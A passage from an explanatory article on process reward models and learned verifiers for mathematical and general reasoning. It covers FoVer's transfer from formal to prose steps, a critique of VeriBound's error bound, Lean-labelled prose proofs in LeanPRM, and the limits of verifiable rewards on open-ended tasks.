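Llama improved most on tasks unlike the training data, but none of Qwen's gains outside mathematics is statistically significant. FoVer's PRMs were also competitive with PRMs trained on human labels or rollouts, but this comparison covers only the last three rows. It excludes mathematics, where those other PRMs should be strongest because they were trained mainly on it.

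Training on exact labels also made one of the PRMs too strict. In a problem that asks for a whole number between 4.2 and 5.444…, a solution rounded the upper limit to 5.44. The rounding doesn't change the answer, but the Llama PRM lowered the step's score from 1.00 to 0.68.

### Does theory explain the transfer?

Rahman and Alsharari (2026), in *VeriBound*, try to explain why labels on formal steps improve judgments of prose. Their main result is an upper limit on a PRM's average error on ordinary reasoning, which in simplified form is

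$$R_\text{test} \le R_\text{train} + \Delta + D(1 + 2\Lambda) + c.$$

$R_\text{train}$ is the PRM's error on the formal training steps, and $\Delta$ is the share of those steps that the checker mislabels. $D$ measures how different the two kinds of text are, and $\Lambda$ measures how sharply the PRM's score can change when the input changes slightly. The last term, $c$, depends on the model's complexity and shrinks as the amount of data grows.

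The bound is uninformative here because $D$ is close to 1. $D$ is the largest difference, over all sets of steps, between the two kinds of text in the probability that a step belongs to the set. For the set of all steps in formal notation, this difference is nearly 1, because the set includes nearly all of FoVer's training steps and hardly any ordinary prose. The right side of the inequality is therefore at least about 1, and an error rate can't exceed 1 anyway. Rahman and Alsharari's calculations use values of $D$ between 0.05 and 0.30, which are hard to reconcile with this definition.

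The bound also assumes that a step has the same correct label in both settings, because $D$ compares only the steps. This assumption fails in the rounding example, where a formal checker marks 5.44 as an error but most readers wouldn't.

The experiments don't resolve the theory's problems. Rahman and Alsharari report that FoVer scored 40.7% on AIME problems when it chose among five solutions. Kamoi and colleagues reported 5.2% and 12.0% when it chose among seven, and choosing among two fewer solutions can't explain such a large difference.

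The evidence for transfer is experimental. Kamoi and colleagues suggest that transfer works because a process reward model gives the same kind of output, "correct" or "incorrect", for both symbols and prose. That may be why training on symbols does so little harm, but it doesn't predict which new tasks will benefit.

### Labelling prose directly

In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) avoid the jump from symbols to prose by labelling prose steps. Claude models wrote proofs in which each sentence came with a matching Lean step. The team withheld Lean's output from the models, which would otherwise have repaired the mistakes the team wanted to label. Lean then checked the proofs, and another model call classified the first failure as either a mathematical error or only a problem with the Lean code. The team labelled every step before the first error correct and all the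 remaining steps, including the error itself, incorrect. This produced 152,005 labelled steps in 10,634 proofs.

The drawback is noisier labels. Claude Opus 5 reviewed 99 of the proofs without seeing their labels. It disputed only 1 of the 52 that the system had marked correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 marked incorrect. The team then removed the types of failure that most often came from the Lean code. Even in the two largest types that remained, Opus judged 13 of 30 rejected steps to be sound.

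The labels were still useful. The table compares a small model, Qwen3-4B, trained on these labels with the same model trained on the human labels of Lightman and colleagues. The last two rows show general-purpose models that were only prompted. Hard2Verify contains difficult open-ended problems, and IMO-GradingBench contains graded Olympiad proofs.

| Verifier | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench | IMO-GradingBench |
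|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 | 53.8 |
| Trained on human labels | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 57.0 |
| Trained on Lean's labels | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 66.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.3 | 85.5 | 79.8 | 83.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.3 | 86.0 | 84.7 | 85.4 |

(The first column is the percentage of proofs with every step labelled correctly. The Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench columns average the accuracy on right and wrong proofs, and the ProcessBench column is an F1 score.)

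LeanPRM-Bench comes from the same process as the training data, so the other three columns are a fairer test. Training on Lean's labels gave higher scores on the two benchmarks of harder problems, while training on human labels gave a score eight points higher on ProcessBench. The benchmarks also define errors differently. LeanPRM can reject a true step that lacks a justification, but ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution.

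### Verifiers that never use a checker

The two general-purpose models read the proofs directly, without translation or Lean, and judged the Olympiad proofs far more accurately than both trained models. This shows that a learned verifier can currently judge proofs written in ordinary language better than any model in this comparison that an exact checker helped to train. The general-purpose models are also much larger, so the result doesn't show that Lean's labels are unhelpful. Claude Fable 5.1 still misjudged about one in seven of the Olympiad proofs, averaged over right and wrong ones.

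Learned verifiers can also train on one another's judgments. DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025) pursues mathematical reasoning that models can verify themselves. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had one model check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. The votes agreed with human labels on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single check. A PRM trained on them scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, slightly above the 66.4 of a PRM trained on labels from a model that could see the right answers. Seeing the answers helped that labelling model, but also made it tend to approve flawed steps whenever the final answer was right.

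Majority votes help only when the errors differ from one check to the next. If a model treats a false theorem as true, every check may approve a proof that uses it. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes failures of this kind. An ordinary language-model judge caught 8 of 10 invalid research-level proofs, but missed cases that presented false background facts in a rigorous style. A stricter procedure, which examined each deduction and traced the outside knowledge it relied on, rejected all ten. The sample was small, and the proofs had been chosen to be difficult.

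In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) improved on the best earlier grader of Olympiad proofs by 26.4% on a measure of agreement with expert scores. They note that checking proofs still relies mainly on expert inspection. But researchers already use learned verifiers where experts would be too slow. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), for example, uses a verifier trained on expert annotations to grade prose proofs of 245 university-level problems.

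### Checking only the formal parts

Many tasks outside mathematics have parts that a program can check. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* builds a system from small operations, each with a contract that its output must satisfy. Some contracts are deterministic, so passing them guarantees the stated property. Others are empirical, so they catch certain bad outputs but can't guarantee a good one.

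Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a flight to Boston and then a hotel near the airport. One operation splits the request into tasks, another puts them in order, and a third chooses a software tool for each. A program can check that every task appears exactly once in the final order, that the hotel comes after the flight if the system recorded that dependency, and that the chosen tools exist. It can't check in the same way whether the task list left out "near the airport" or whether a model recorded the right dependencies.

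Careful design can let deterministic contracts cover more of the work. For example, one operation explains terms in a text by inserting entries from a fixed dictionary. Added explanations are normally hard to check, but this operation may insert nothing else, so a program can confirm that nothing from the original is missing and that every addition is a dictionary entry. A learned model still chooses which terms to explain.

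This system beat models trained with reinforcement learning by an average of 27.8 points on benchmarks for programming and customer-service dialogue. It is unclear how much the contracts contributed. When the search picked at random among all programs with valid types, the median score fell from 65.6% to 17.5%, even though the contracts and types stayed in place. So the checks on individual steps weren't enough by themselves, and most of the advantage came from comparing results with known answers to guide the search.

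### Tasks that no checker covers

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* excludes summarisation and open-ended writing, where quality is a matter of judgment. A program can confirm that every quotation in a summary appears in the source and that the summary is under 200 words, but not that it includes the most important point, because nobody has a formal definition of importance to test against. Nor is there a formal definition of a clear explanation or a research question worth pursuing.

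Kamoi and colleagues could measure FoVer's improvement on timetables and everyday sentences because those tasks all have a right answer. The results might suggest that training on exact labels could also help with summaries or research plans, but testing this would require reliable human judgments of those outputs.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Training methods that depend on exact rewards would tend to widen it, because they can directly improve a model only on tasks where a program can check whether the model succeeded.
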